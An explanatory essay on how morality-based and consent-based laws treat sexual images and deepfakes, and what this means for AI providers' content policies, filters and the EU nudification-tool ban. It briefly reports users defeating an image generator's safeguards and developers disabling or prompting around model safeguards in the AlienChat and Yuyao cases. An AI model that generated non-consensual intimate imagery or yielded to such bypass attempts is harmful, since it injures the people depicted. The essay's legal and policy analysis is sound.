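# Whose Values Should Govern AI Rules on Sexual Images and Likeness?

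## What do laws disagree about, and why must an AI provider take a side?

Laws on sexual images are based on two ideas of what makes an image wrong. A *morality-based law* treats the image as wrong because it offends or corrupts public morals, regardless of who agreed to it. A *consent-based law* treats it as wrong because the person shown did not agree to it being made or shared. Many countries enforce both kinds of law, and their courts can handle the overlap because a judge decides one case at a time under one country's law.

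An AI *provider*, the company that trains or offers a model and sets the rules for its use, typically serves the same model to users in many countries and must decide in advance which images the model will make. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list sexual images made without consent among the well-documented misuses of AI, but say there is limited systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. The choice of rules became urgent in January 2026, when people were using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised edits of images of real people.

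### What each kind of law looks for

Obscenity and decency laws are the main morality-based laws. *Obscenity* is the legal category for sexual material that a community's standards condemn, and the test for it differs by country. *Understanding Non-Consensual Dissemination of Intimate Images Laws in India* (Sharma, 2021) describes two provisions of India's Information Technology Act 2000. Section 67 punishes anyone who publishes or transmits material that is lascivious, appeals to the prurient interest or tends to deprave and corrupt its likely audience. Section 67A sets heavier penalties for publishing sexually explicit acts. Sharma finds Indian judges willing to treat nearly all explicit material as obscene, whereas the US Supreme Court held in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997) that sexual expression can be indecent without being obscene. Whether strict or lax, such tests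 concern the material and its viewers, so the consent of the person pictured makes no difference to the offence.

The same Indian statute also makes it an offence, under section 66E, to capture, publish or transmit an image of a person's private area without consent. The penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 200,000 rupees, or both. Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* has a fuller scheme for what it calls *intimate images*. These show a person's private parts, even under underwear, a private activity such as showering or sex, or a person without the religious or cultural attire that she consistently wears in public. In every case, the image must show her in circumstances where an ordinary reasonable person would expect privacy. The Act also covers altered material. Consent must be express, voluntary and informed.

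*Non-consensual intimate imagery* means intimate images, real or synthetic, that someone makes, shares or threatens to share without the consent of the person shown. McGlynn and Erika Rackley, two British law professors, call making or sharing such images "image-based sexual abuse" and classify it as a form of sexual violence. A person's *likeness* is their recognisable face, body or voice, and a *sexual deepfake* is a synthetic or altered sexual image of an identifiable real person. Dunn (2024), in *Legal Definitions of Intimate Images in the Age of Sexual Deepfakes*, describes how some people make deepfakes by swapping a face into existing pornography, while others use a *nudification tool*, software that turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. Newer generators can produce the whole scene from scratch.

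Two Indonesian laws treat consent to sexual images differently. Research staff at Indonesia's parliament compared them in DPR RI's *Kajian Evaluasi dan Pemantauan Pelaksanaan Undang-Undang Nomor 44 Tahun 2008 tentang Pornografi*, a late 2023 review of the Pornography Law. Under that law, making another person the object of pornographic content is an offence even if that person consents. Under the law on sexual violence, a sexual recording is an offence when it is made against the will of the person recorded or without their consent. The staff suggested that the Pornography Law could adopt the consent standard, and warned that an inconsistency in its text could turn victims into defendants.

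### Four requests

Four requests to an image generator bring out where the two kinds of law part company.

- **Request A:** an explicit image of an imaginary adult.
- **Request B:** a fake nude of a real colleague who has not agreed.
- **Request C:** an alteration of a real person's photograph that shows no nudity but that she would find degrading, such as putting her in a bikini or removing her veil.
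- **Request D:** an explicit image of herself, at the request of a consenting adult.

The table gives the verdicts of a pure law of each kind. Real statutes are messier.

| Request | Pure morality-based law | Pure consent-based law |
|---|---|---|
| A: imaginary adult | Wrong, because the content offends | No wrong, because nobody's consent is missing |
| B: fake nude of a colleague | Wrong, because the content offends | Wrong, because she did not agree |
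| C: degrading edit without nudity | Depends on local standards of decency | Wrong if the law protects likeness or a broad idea of intimacy; otherwise no wrong |
| D: consenting adult's own image | Wrong, because her agreement is no defence | No wrong, because she agreed |

Laws split most clearly on Request A. The definition of pornography in Indonesia's 2008 bill included sketches, animations and cartoons, according to the unofficial translation in Indonesia Matters' *Porn Laws in English* (2008). Under a definition like that, a drawing can break the law even if it depicts no real person. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, takes the opposite approach to drawings. Comics and cartoons would not usually count as intimate images even when they represent a real person, according to its *Image-Based Abuse Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (2025), and when the person is imaginary, there is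 no one to make the complaint.

On request D, the Indian provisions may lead to different results. Sharma reads sections 67 and 67A as making it a crime for adults to send each other explicit images of themselves, even when both agree, though she found few court decisions on the point. Section 66E would not criminalize the exchange.

Both kinds of law reach the same verdict on request B, but they differ on who can be prosecuted. Under a consent-based law, the colleague is the complainant, and only someone who made or shared the picture without her agreement can be liable. Under a morality-based law, the picture itself is illegal, and anyone involved in it may be liable. A woman whose face was pasted onto another body wasn't involved, but she may first have to persuade the police that the picture is fake. If the recording is real, she may be convicted for appearing in it. An Indonesian woman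 was sentenced to three years as the "object or model" of a video that she said her ex-husband had sold without her consent. Indonesia's Constitutional Court reported her case in *Pornography Law Not Prejudiced against Gender, Court Rejects Petition* (2020), when it upheld the relevant article.

The legal ground for a conviction can also affect the sentence. Sharma examines *State of West Bengal v. Animesh Boxi*, which in 2018 produced India's first conviction for what the press calls revenge porn. Boxi had allegedly hacked his girlfriend's phone for intimate pictures, threatened to publish them, and then uploaded them to a pornography site. The court gave him four months under section 66E, the consent provision, and a total of three years and four months under sections 67 and 67A. Sharma concludes that Indian courts give obscenity more weight than privacy. The sentences support a narrower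 conclusion, because section 67, the general obscenity offence, brought the same four months as the consent offence. The whole difference comes from the three years under section 67A for explicit content. Still, the four months under section 66E were a ninth of the three-year maximum.

Consent-based laws disagree with one another about Request C. A morality-based law may allow a bikini. The magazine Inside Indonesia points out that the official commentary on the Pornography Law excludes photographs of models in beachwear, in specific contexts, from what counts as pornographic. In such a context, the woman in the edited picture has no grounds for complaint, because the picture doesn't offend public morals. Australia's Act better protects the woman whose veil was removed, because it has a provision on religious attire, but its treatment of the bikini edit is harder to predict. The picture must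 show circumstances in which people expect privacy, and eSafety's guidance says a topless bather on a public beach would probably have no such expectation. That reasoning suits a real bather, who chose to be there, but it fits badly when a stranger used a computer to put the woman on a beach in a bikini.

A law that protects likeness avoids the puzzle. France's criminal code, for example, forbids people to share a fabricated picture of a person, nude or not, without her consent unless the fakery is obvious or clearly labelled (Blum-Dumontet, 2026, *Consent, Not Nudity, Should Define Image-Based Abuse Laws*).

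Lists of body parts handle request C poorly because what counts as intimate varies from person to person. *Explicit Harms of Non-Explicit Images* (2026), by Chayn, an organisation that supports survivors of gender-based violence, draws on 64 interviews with survivors, other community members and experts, focusing on Pakistan and its diaspora. Participants said a picture of a woman with uncovered hair, or beside a man from outside her family, could put her in danger. The same picture may be trivial for a woman in another household. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Has Your Family Seen This?* reaches the same conclusion about India, where a photograph of someone lying down or eating a meal may be intimate for one person and not for another. A provider that writes "no nudity" into its rules is therefore choosing whose sense of intimacy to follow.

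All four requests concern adults. Sexual images of children are not in dispute, because laws based on morality and laws based on consent both condemn them. The images offend public morals, and a child cannot consent, as Australia's Act states in its definition of consent. Canada's child pornography offence covers both real and synthetic images, Dunn notes, and in 2023 a Canadian court convicted a man who had made sexual deepfakes of children. The dispute over whose values should govern images of adults gives no reason to vary the rules on images of children by country, culture or user.

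### How a provider's choice takes effect

A provider puts its answers into a *content policy*, its written rules on what the model may produce. Engineers train the model on examples until it tends to decline what the policy forbids. Because a trained model still sometimes produces forbidden content, the provider usually adds filters, which are separate programs. An input filter checks the prompt and any uploaded photograph before the model runs. An output filter checks the finished picture and withholds it if, for example, its nudity score passes a threshold the company has chosen. Users who keep requesting forbidden content may get a warning or lose their accounts. The provider can also use *geoblocking*, which switches a function off for users whose connection or account places them in a given country.

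These tools differ in reach, which matters when countries disagree. A refusal trained into a model normally applies everywhere the model is used, even if engineers added it with one country in mind. Filters and geoblocks can vary by country. Users can sometimes get around any of these tools. Dunn recounts that before sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X in January 2024, users of the message board 4chan had challenged one another to get past an image generator's safeguards, and had succeeded. Filters and account penalties also depend on the provider running the model on its own machines, because people who download a model and run it themselves can leave the filters out.

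The provider also has to make its decision before many laws apply. Australia's Act prohibits posting an intimate image without consent, or threatening to post it, so it doesn't cover a fake nude that never leaves its maker's phone. But a provider has to decide whether to generate the image before anyone knows whether the user will post it. By the time a user breaks the law, the provider has already supplied the picture.

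### Why no setting is neutral

If the provider refuses request A, adults in countries that permit such pictures are held to the standard of countries that forbid them. If it allows the request, it disregards the objection that the forbidding countries have written into law. The provider may refuse for other reasons, such as nervous advertisers or the difficulty of telling adult users from children, but the user is denied the picture either way.

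A provider that leaves the setting to each user is still taking a side, because it assumes that private choice should decide, and morality-based laws deny that. Following the law of each user's country lets governments decide instead, so the protection of the colleague in request B depends on where the person with her photograph is. Blum-Dumontet reports that 110 countries had no law against image-based abuse as of January 2025. Obscenity law would apply to the fake nude in some of those countries, but its terms may do little to help the colleague.

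Even a provider that decides to require consent will struggle to apply that rule, because it cannot see whether consent was given. Request B and request D can reach the model in the same form, as a photograph of a woman and an instruction to make a nude of her. The photograph does not show who is asking or whether she agreed. The provider can refuse both requests, which denies the woman who wanted a picture of herself. It can allow both, which lets users who lie harm people like the colleague. Or it can demand proof that the user is the person in the photograph, which means collecting identity data from people who want explicit images of themselves.

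## How do laws based on public morality define the offence?

Under morality-based laws, a court considers the material, the people likely to see it and what the accused did with it. The court does not have to decide whether the person in the photograph consented, which is the question a provider finds hardest. The test that India and the United States adopted from England arose from a dispute over a religious pamphlet.

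### From Hicklin to Miller

In *R v Hicklin* (1868), Lord Chief Justice Cockburn defined obscene material by its tendency "to deprave and corrupt those whose minds are open to such immoral influences", if it might fall into their hands. Under this definition, material could be banned for everybody because it might corrupt the most impressionable readers. The case concerned Henry Scott, a metal broker and Protestant activist in Wolverhampton, who resold a pamphlet about the questions that Catholic priests supposedly put to women in confession. Local magistrates had ordered police to seize 252 copies, and Cockburn sided with the magistrates. Scott wanted to discredit the Catholic Church, but the court held that a good motive was no defence.

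Parliament kept the key words in the Obscene Publications Act 1959 but narrowed the offence. Jurors must now consider the work as a whole and its likely audience, and a publisher can argue that publication served the public good, for instance as literature. Material that merely disgusts is not obscene. Ormerod and Laird (2021), in *Obscene communication and publication offences*, describe how the Court of Appeal quashed a conviction over an issue of the magazine *Oz* because the trial judge had let jurors think that "obscene" meant repulsive or filthy. But the corruption need not lead to any conduct. Under *DPP v Whyte* (1972), material that only feeds private fantasies can be obscene, even if its readers are already depraved.

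American courts used Cockburn's test too, until the Supreme Court rejected it in 1957. Their present test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). Miller had advertised illustrated sex books by mass mailing, and one envelope of brochures reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager opened it with his mother. The Court held that a state may punish sexual material only if all of the following are true:

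1. "The average person, applying contemporary community standards", would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
2. The work shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The first part of the test replaces Cockburn's impressionable reader with the average person. The second limits the offence to what the Court called "hard core" sexual conduct, and the third protects serious work even if most people dislike it.

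### One country, many standards

The Court declined to set a national standard for what is prurient or patently offensive because it considered the country too big and diverse for one. It saw no reason why people in Maine or Mississippi should have to accept what Las Vegas or New York tolerates. Jurors therefore decide the first two parts of the test as questions of fact, drawing on what they know of their own community. The Court held in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987) that the third part, the work's value, doesn't depend on local acceptance.

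The same picture can therefore be lawful in one state and criminal in another, even if the two statutes match word for word. In 1994, a jury in Memphis, Tennessee, convicted a California couple over pictures on their members-only computer bulletin board. A postal inspector had downloaded the files in Memphis, and an appeals court upheld the use of Memphis's standards.

In 1964, two U.S. Supreme Court justices warned that local standards would keep material out of some places, because sellers would stay away rather than risk prosecution to find out what a town would accept. The Court replied in *Miller* that a national standard would deny people material that their own communities accept. Both points seem right, and an AI provider that applies one content policy worldwide creates the second problem on a larger scale.

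### Why consent is no defence

*Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Miller*, concerned two Atlanta cinemas that showed explicit films behind a plain entrance, with a sign restricting admission to people over 21. The trial judge had thought this lawful, given fair warning to the public and reasonable protection for minors. The Supreme Court held that obscene films are not immune from regulation just because the audience consists of consenting adults. As well as protecting minors and warning the public, states could protect the quality of life, the "total community environment" and possibly public safety. The Court drew on an argument by the law professor Alexander Bickel, who would have left a man alone with an obscene book in his room but thought that an open market in such books changes the world for everyone else and "intrudes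 upon us all, want it or not".

The ruling concerned the consent of viewers, but the consent of the person pictured fails as a defence for a similar reason. If the offence is a wrong against the public, a performer's consent can't excuse it.

English prosecutors nevertheless take consent into account, although the statute hasn't changed. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's official guidance, *Obscene Publications*, they are unlikely to prosecute over sexual material if the activity shown is consensual, causes no serious harm and has no other link to crime, and the material is likely to reach only adults who are not vulnerable. The guidance concerns consent to the activity, not to the picture. If a man posts a recording of consensual sex against his former partner's wishes, the guidance weighs against an obscenity charge, and she has to rely on the separate offence of disclosing private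 sexual images.

### Four laws in force

D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover* came before courts in three countries within eight years. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions of its translator and publisher in 1957, a London jury acquitted Penguin Books in 1960, and India's Supreme Court upheld a Bombay bookseller's conviction in 1964. In each case, different people applied a different test to much the same book.

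The table compares the main offences in Indonesia, India, Japan and China.

| Law | Material | What the accused must have done | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia: Pornography Law 2008 | Pictures, text, sound, conversation or gestures with obscene or sexually exploitative content that breaks society's norms of decency | Made, distributed, offered or provided it, among other acts | 12 years; 10 under the matching offence in the new Criminal Code |
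| India: Information Technology Act, section 67 | Electronic material that is lascivious, appeals to prurient interest or tends to deprave and corrupt its likely audience | Published or transmitted it, or caused someone else to | 3 years; 5 for a repeat offence |
| Japan: Penal Code, Article 175 | "Obscene" documents, pictures, recordings or data, with no definition in the article | Distributed it, displayed it publicly or kept it for sale | 2 years |
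| China: Criminal Law, Articles 363 to 367 | Material that explicitly depicts sexual acts or blatantly promotes pornography, except medical works and art or literature of value | Produced, copied, published, sold or disseminated it for profit; or disseminated it without profit, in serious cases | Life for the gravest offences for profit; 2 years for ordinary dissemination without profit |

India's section 67 combines the English phrase "deprave and corrupt" with the American "prurient interest". The country's Supreme Court applied *Hicklin* in the Chatterley case but abandoned it in *Aveek Sarkar v. State of West Bengal* (2014), which concerned a magazine photograph of the tennis player Boris Becker posing nude with his fiancée. The judges considered the picture's message against racism and applied contemporary community standards. The official commentary on Indonesia's new Criminal Code,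 in force since January 2026, likewise ties the meaning of pornography to society's standards at a given time and place.

An American juror is supposed to report what the community accepts, whereas a Japanese judge may have to correct it. Japanese courts define material as obscene if it needlessly arouses sexual desire, offends an ordinary person's sense of sexual shame and violates good sexual morals. In the Chatterley case, Japan's Supreme Court added that judges should hold to that standard even if most people's moral sense had become dulled.

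All four laws can cover Request A, the explicit picture of an imaginary adult, since none requires the picture to show a real person. In 2007 Japan's Supreme Court upheld a publisher's conviction over a manga. The laws differ more on which acts they punish. China and Indonesia punish production itself, although the commentary on Indonesia's 2008 law exempts people who make material for themselves. In Japan and India the prosecution must prove distribution, display or transmission, or in Japan possession for sale. An image generator that sends a finished picture to a user could plausibly be transmitting it, so this distinction may give an online provider little protection.

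### AlienChat: obscenity with nobody in the picture

A Chinese court has applied these provisions to AI text that depicted no real person. The makers of AlienChat, a companion app launched in Shanghai in 2023, promised young people intimacy and emotional support from AI characters. By April 2024, when users reported it to the authorities, the app had more than 116,000 users, 24,000 of them paying, and had collected over 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in fees, according to Cao (2026) in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*.

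The two defendants had connected the app to an overseas language model and written its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, quotes phrases the trial court found in the prompt, including "explicit sexual content is allowed". Investigators examined 12,495 chats from a random sample of 150 paying users. They classed 3,618 of the chats (29%) as obscene, and all but nine of the users had at least one such chat.

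In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both defendants of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one defendant to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. Cao reports that the court held the software itself to be obscene material because it frequently generated explicit content. The judges also found that the model would not have kept producing such content if the defendants hadn't repeatedly rewritten the prompt.

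The defence argued that nobody had suffered. In the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, the defence lawyer Zhou Xiaoyang pointed out that the chats were one-to-one, that nobody had shared them publicly and that users had steered them. Zhang writes that the trial court accepted that the chats lacked the character of dissemination but still found serious social harm, and noted that the quantity of material, the number of members and the income all far exceeded the criminal thresholds. Consent had no bearing on the result, even though the users had paid for the conversations and the characters were imaginary.

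The appeal ended on 3 December 2026, when the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court kept both sentences but changed the offence to producing *and disseminating* obscene material for profit, as 刘 (2026) reported for The Beijing News in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. That change is hard to reconcile with the trial court's concession about private chats. An English court might have had less difficulty, because in *R v Smith* (2012) the Court of Appeal accepted that an obscene online conversation with one other person was a publication.

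Some Chinese lawyers doubt that the developers were the real authors. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that they had supplied a tool and at most helped users create pornography, so it was odd to jail them and not the users. A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, answered that objection in a later case about images as well as text. Legal Daily's (法治日报) *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes how six people disabled a model's safeguards and sold access on a foreign platform. The service generated more than 370,000 still images and about $24,000 in revenue. Experts or officials classed over 9,000 of a sample of 12,500 as obscene. The defendants said users had picked the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users acted only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants controlled the output and were its producers. Their sentences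 ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months.

Both courts relied on the fact that a model's safeguards had been deliberately bypassed. A provider has a better defence if it maintains its filters and a determined user gets around them, though Chinese regulations still require it to take corrective measures. The Yuyao judge, Zhu Zhanglin, also thought that courts should consider at sentencing how easily AI inflates the number of images, and whether the material circulated publicly or stayed in a closed exchange.

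### Devlin's case and Hart's reply

The AlienChat defence assumed that a crime requires an injured person. Patrick Devlin, an English judge, attacked that assumption in a 1959 lecture that he later included in *The Enforcement of Morals*. In 1957, a government committee under John Wolfenden had recommended legalising private sex between consenting men because it considered some private morality to be none of the law's business.

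Devlin replied that shared moral ideas hold a society together as much as its government does. He argued that if a society may punish treason to protect itself, it may also punish immorality that threatens those bonds. Because a victim's consent is no defence to killing or seriously injuring them, he reasoned that the law must be protecting a principle as well as the victim. Devlin would have relied on ordinary jurors to identify the shared morality. He wanted the law to step in only when people felt real revulsion, rather than dislike, and to allow as much tolerance and privacy as society safely could.

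Religious and conservative writers add that consent is not a sufficient standard. It settles whether one person has a complaint against another, but people can agree to things that degrade them. The Catholic Catechism holds that pornography gravely injures the dignity of performers, sellers and the public. Many Muslim scholars regard modesty as a duty to God, which no individual can waive. The American legal philosopher Robert George, in *Making Men Moral* (1993), compares public morals to a natural environment that many small private acts can spoil, and in which parents must then raise their children. Zhu Wei, a Chinese legal scholar whom Cao interviewed, applied similar reasoning to AlienChat, arguing that sexual talk stops being a private matter once a platform amplifies it for profit.

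H. L. A. Hart, then professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, answered Devlin in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). He saw no evidence that societies collapse when their sexual morals change. If Devlin meant that a society *is* its current morality, then every change of morals would replace one society with another, but only by definition. Unlike Devlin, Hart thought the law could refuse consent as a defence to violence in order to protect people from themselves, without enforcing morality for its own sake. He also argued that people's distress at knowing others do things they condemn can't justify punishment, because people would then be free to do only what nobody minded.

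Hart accepted laws against public indecency because they protect people who can't avoid the sight. On his view, a state could punish Miller for sending unwanted brochures but should not have interfered with the Atlanta cinemas, provided they kept children out. Nor should it have interfered with AlienChat's adult users.

Hart's reply seems decisive against the claim that society would disintegrate. It is weaker against Bickel and George, who need only show that the shared environment gets worse. That is still a factual claim, but the majority in the cinema case held that states could act on it without conclusive proof.

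### The objection from vagueness

Even someone who accepts Devlin's principle may doubt that legislators can turn it into a clear law. Justice William Brennan wrote the 1957 opinion that replaced *Hicklin*, but by 1973 he was dissenting in the cinema case. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* recounts his conclusion that the Court could not find a workable line between obscene and other material, and that attempts to suppress obscene material would also suppress the rest. He would have limited the law to protecting children and unwilling adults.

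The majority in *Miller* answered that the Constitution doesn't demand "god-like precision". They reasoned that every criminal law has marginal cases, and that a seller of hard-core material has fair notice if state law spells out the conduct the material may not show. English judges have likewise rejected a challenge to the 1959 Act for uncertainty. But Ormerod and Laird write that whether something counts as depravity seems to depend on how violently the judge and jury disapprove of it, though they acknowledge that the same looseness lets the law change with public morals.

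The majority's answer works best for a shopkeeper who knows the town. An AI provider has to turn "patently offensive" into a filter threshold before any jury has seen the picture, and for communities its engineers may never have visited. It can also be unclear which act makes up the offence. In the AlienChat case, 刘 recounts, police first investigated illegal use of an information network, then detained one defendant for producing obscene material. Prosecutors approved the arrest for the network offence and for producing and disseminating obscene material, but charged only disseminating. The trial court convicted for producing, and the appeal court for both producing and disseminating.

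## How do laws based on consent define the offence?

Under a consent-based law, a prosecutor usually has to prove that the picture shows an identifiable person, that it is intimate, that the accused did something forbidden with it (such as making it, sharing it or threatening to share it), and that the person shown did not agree. The prosecutor usually also has to prove a mental element, meaning what the accused knew, believed or intended. Legislators accept this outline but disagree about nearly every part. The colleague in Request B may therefore have a case in one country as soon as someone makes a fake nude of her, and in another only after someone has published it and it has hurt her.

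### The person, the picture and the act

Under the US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a person can be identifiable by their face or by a distinctive birthmark. The Act covers fakes only if a reasonable person could not tell them from real pictures. In England and Wales, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made it an offence to create a fake intimate image that appears to be a photograph or film. A nude cartoon of a colleague therefore falls outside both laws, even if it humiliates her.

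The laws differ more on what the accused must have done. The American offence covers people who publish a picture online or threaten to. The English offences apply at an earlier stage. Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, as amended in January 2024, it is an offence to share an intimate image without consent, and showing it to one other person counts as sharing. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been an offence to make a fake or to ask someone for one, even if nobody makes it and wherever the person asked is. Typing a prompt into an image generator does not clearly fit the requesting offence, because the statute refers to requests to persons. But a user who receives the picture has plausibly created it.

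Article 14-2 of South Korea's special Act on sexual crimes covers anyone who edits a person's face, body or voice into a sexual form against that person's will. In 2024, after a scandal over deepfakes of schoolgirls and students on the messaging service Telegram, legislators extended the article to people who knowingly possess, buy, store or watch such material.

The European Union's Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, sets a minimum for member states' criminal laws. States have until 14 June 2027 to comply, according to Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world*. Article 5, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)105*, covers making intimate material accessible to the public. For fakes, the directive requires an offence only where the person shown appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, so member states may not have to criminalise a simple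 fake nude.

| Law | Act | Picture | Mental element and other conditions | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales: sharing | Sharing, or threatening to share | Real or fake, showing an "intimate state" | For basic sharing: no reasonable belief in consent, and no reasonable excuse | 6 months; 2 years for threats or a graver purpose |
| England and Wales: creation | Making a fake, or requesting one | Looks like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state | No reasonable belief in consent, and no reasonable excuse | 6 months |
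| United States: TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishing online, or threatening to | Nude or sexually explicit; a fake must pass for real | Knowing publication; harm intended or caused; no public concern | 2 years; 18 months for threats to publish a fake |
| EU: Directive 2024/1385 | Making accessible to the public; threatening to, in order to coerce | Real: intimate parts or explicit activity. Fake: explicit activity | Intentional conduct, likely to cause serious harm | Set by each country; the maximum must be at least 1 year |
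| South Korea: Article 14-2 | Editing, distributing, possessing or watching | Altered images, video or sound that may cause sexual desire or shame | Intentional conduct; no purpose to distribute needed since 2024 | 7 years, or more if distributed online for profit; 3 for possessing or watching |

The terms in the table are for images of adults.

Punishing someone who makes a fake and keeps it to himself is harder to justify. In *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2020), the philosopher Carl Öhman points out that most people accept a private sexual fantasy about an acquaintance but condemn a deepfake that nobody else ever sees, even though the deepfake seems to add little to the fantasy. He argues that deepfakes as a practice help keep women in a lower position. That is an argument about society, closer to Bickel's than to one about an individual's consent. A defender of the English offence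 could reply more simply that a picture, unlike a fantasy, can leak, and that the colleague never agreed to bear that risk.

### What counts as consent

The TAKE IT DOWN Act defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud and coercion. Agreeing to the creation of a picture, or sharing it with someone, does not count as consent to its publication. But lack of consent is an element only of the offence for fakes. For a real picture of an adult, the prosecutor must instead show that the person depicted had a reasonable expectation of privacy and did not voluntarily expose what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting.

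The Act also exempts a person who publishes an intimate picture "of himself or herself", which protects the woman in Request D. Before the Act passed, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American victims' organisation, pointed out that this exemption, read literally, also protects a man who posts a recording of himself with a woman who objects.

Under English law, consent can be general, as long as it covers the particular act. An accused who wrongly believed he had consent is not guilty of the creation offence or the basic sharing offence if his belief was reasonable, and a court will consider what he did to find out whether the person consented. A user who uploads a colleague's photograph without asking her would struggle to meet that test.

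### Must the offender mean harm?

England's first offence of sharing private sexual images without consent, created in 2015, required proof that the accused intended to cause distress. A man who shared his former partner's pictures in a group chat to amuse his friends could therefore argue that he never meant her to find out.

McGlynn and other campaigners argued that lack of consent should be enough for the offence, whatever the offender's motive. In their view, the offender wrongs the victim by making a sexual decision that belonged to her, and she loses the same control whether he acted out of spite, for money or for amusement. Requiring proof of motive also makes the trial focus on the offender's thoughts, which are harder to prove than his actions.

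Supporters of a motive requirement would reserve prison for people who set out to hurt or exploit someone. They fear that a broader rule would restrict free speech and catch foolish teenagers or people with a legitimate reason to show a picture. *People v. Austin*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2019, is a hard case for both sides. Bethany Austin had found nude pictures that a neighbour sent to her fiancé. After the engagement ended, he told relatives that Austin was to blame, and she sent his cousin a letter giving her side, along with four of the pictures. Prosecutors charged her under a state law that required no malicious motive, and she argued that the law violated her freedom of speech. The court upheld it, reasoning that the sender's motive does not affect the harm to the woman pictured.

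That seems right about the harm. It doesn't settle how much blame Austin deserved, since she was defending herself, though she could have done so without the pictures.

Under the present English offence, sharing without consent carries up to six months in prison, or up to two years if the offender meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for someone's sexual gratification. Someone in Austin's position could be guilty of the basic offence unless she proved that she had a reasonable excuse. Part of the dispute is therefore about the burden of proof, because a motive requirement makes the prosecutor prove a bad purpose instead of leaving the accused to prove a good one, as the basic English offence does.

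The same dispute arose over making sexual deepfakes. In 2024 the British government proposed to punish makers only if they sought to cause distress or obtain sexual gratification. Charlotte Owen, a member of the House of Lords, campaigned for a test of consent alone, and the 2025 Act adopted it. Ministers kept a defence of reasonable excuse but must review its operation within two years. In 2024 South Korea similarly dropped its requirement that the maker of a deepfake intended to distribute it. The UN Convention against Cybercrime lets countries require an intent to cause harm.

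American and EU legislators added harm to the consent test. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires that the publisher intended psychological, financial or reputational harm, or that the publication caused it. A prosecutor who proves that the publication caused harm doesn't have to prove malice, but the trial may then depend on how badly the woman suffered. The EU directive requires conduct "likely to cause serious harm", which a court can find without evidence of her actual distress. A judge can still decide that a picture was not bad enough to meet the "serious" standard. McGlynn's argument also applies here, because a woman who copes well, or never finds out, has lost the same control over her image as one who suffers.

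### From the person who shares to the company that makes the tool

All the offences described so far concern what an individual did with a picture. An AI provider that generates a fake nude may never publish it and knows nothing about the woman shown. Legislators have therefore added duties for companies, starting with platforms that host images.

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection regulator, began enforcing the duty in May 2026. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* created a similar British duty, which has been in force since 29 June and extends to substantially identical copies. A British platform may refuse if it considers that the content is not covered or that the complainant is not the person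 shown. The American Act gives platforms a reason to remove images before checking them, because it protects platforms that take down lawful pictures in good faith.

The FTC has tried to apply the removal duty to nudification tools by sending warning letters to 12 websites, as reported in Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance*. The FTC (2026) told recipients it had reason to believe they were covered platforms without a removal process, and that each violation could cost up to $53,088. But a nudification site could set up a process, honour every request and go on making fakes without breaching that duty. Removal also depends on the victim knowing the picture exists.

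The EU went further and banned the tools. The ban comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, and it took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It concerns AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without consent. A provider may not place such a system on the EU market in either of two cases:

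1. Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

The second case matters for general-purpose providers because almost any capable image editor could undress a photograph without safeguards, so a provider's liability will usually depend on the safeguards it has. The regulation's recitals, which explain its provisions, suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider doesn't have to stop every determined user, but it must respond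 when someone reports a way around its filters. Under the recitals, what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases the system, for example as open source.

This changes what a regulator has to prove. A criminal case over Request B involves a particular colleague who did not consent. Under the EU ban, a regulator can act against a product because it readily makes such pictures, even if no victim has come forward. The Chinese courts that convicted AI developers did not need a victim either.

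The EU ban sets a stricter standard for consent than English law. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover "that generation or manipulation". A model who licenses her likeness for any number of future nudes has probably given the general consent that English law accepts. It is much less clear whether she has given specific consent to each picture under the EU ban.

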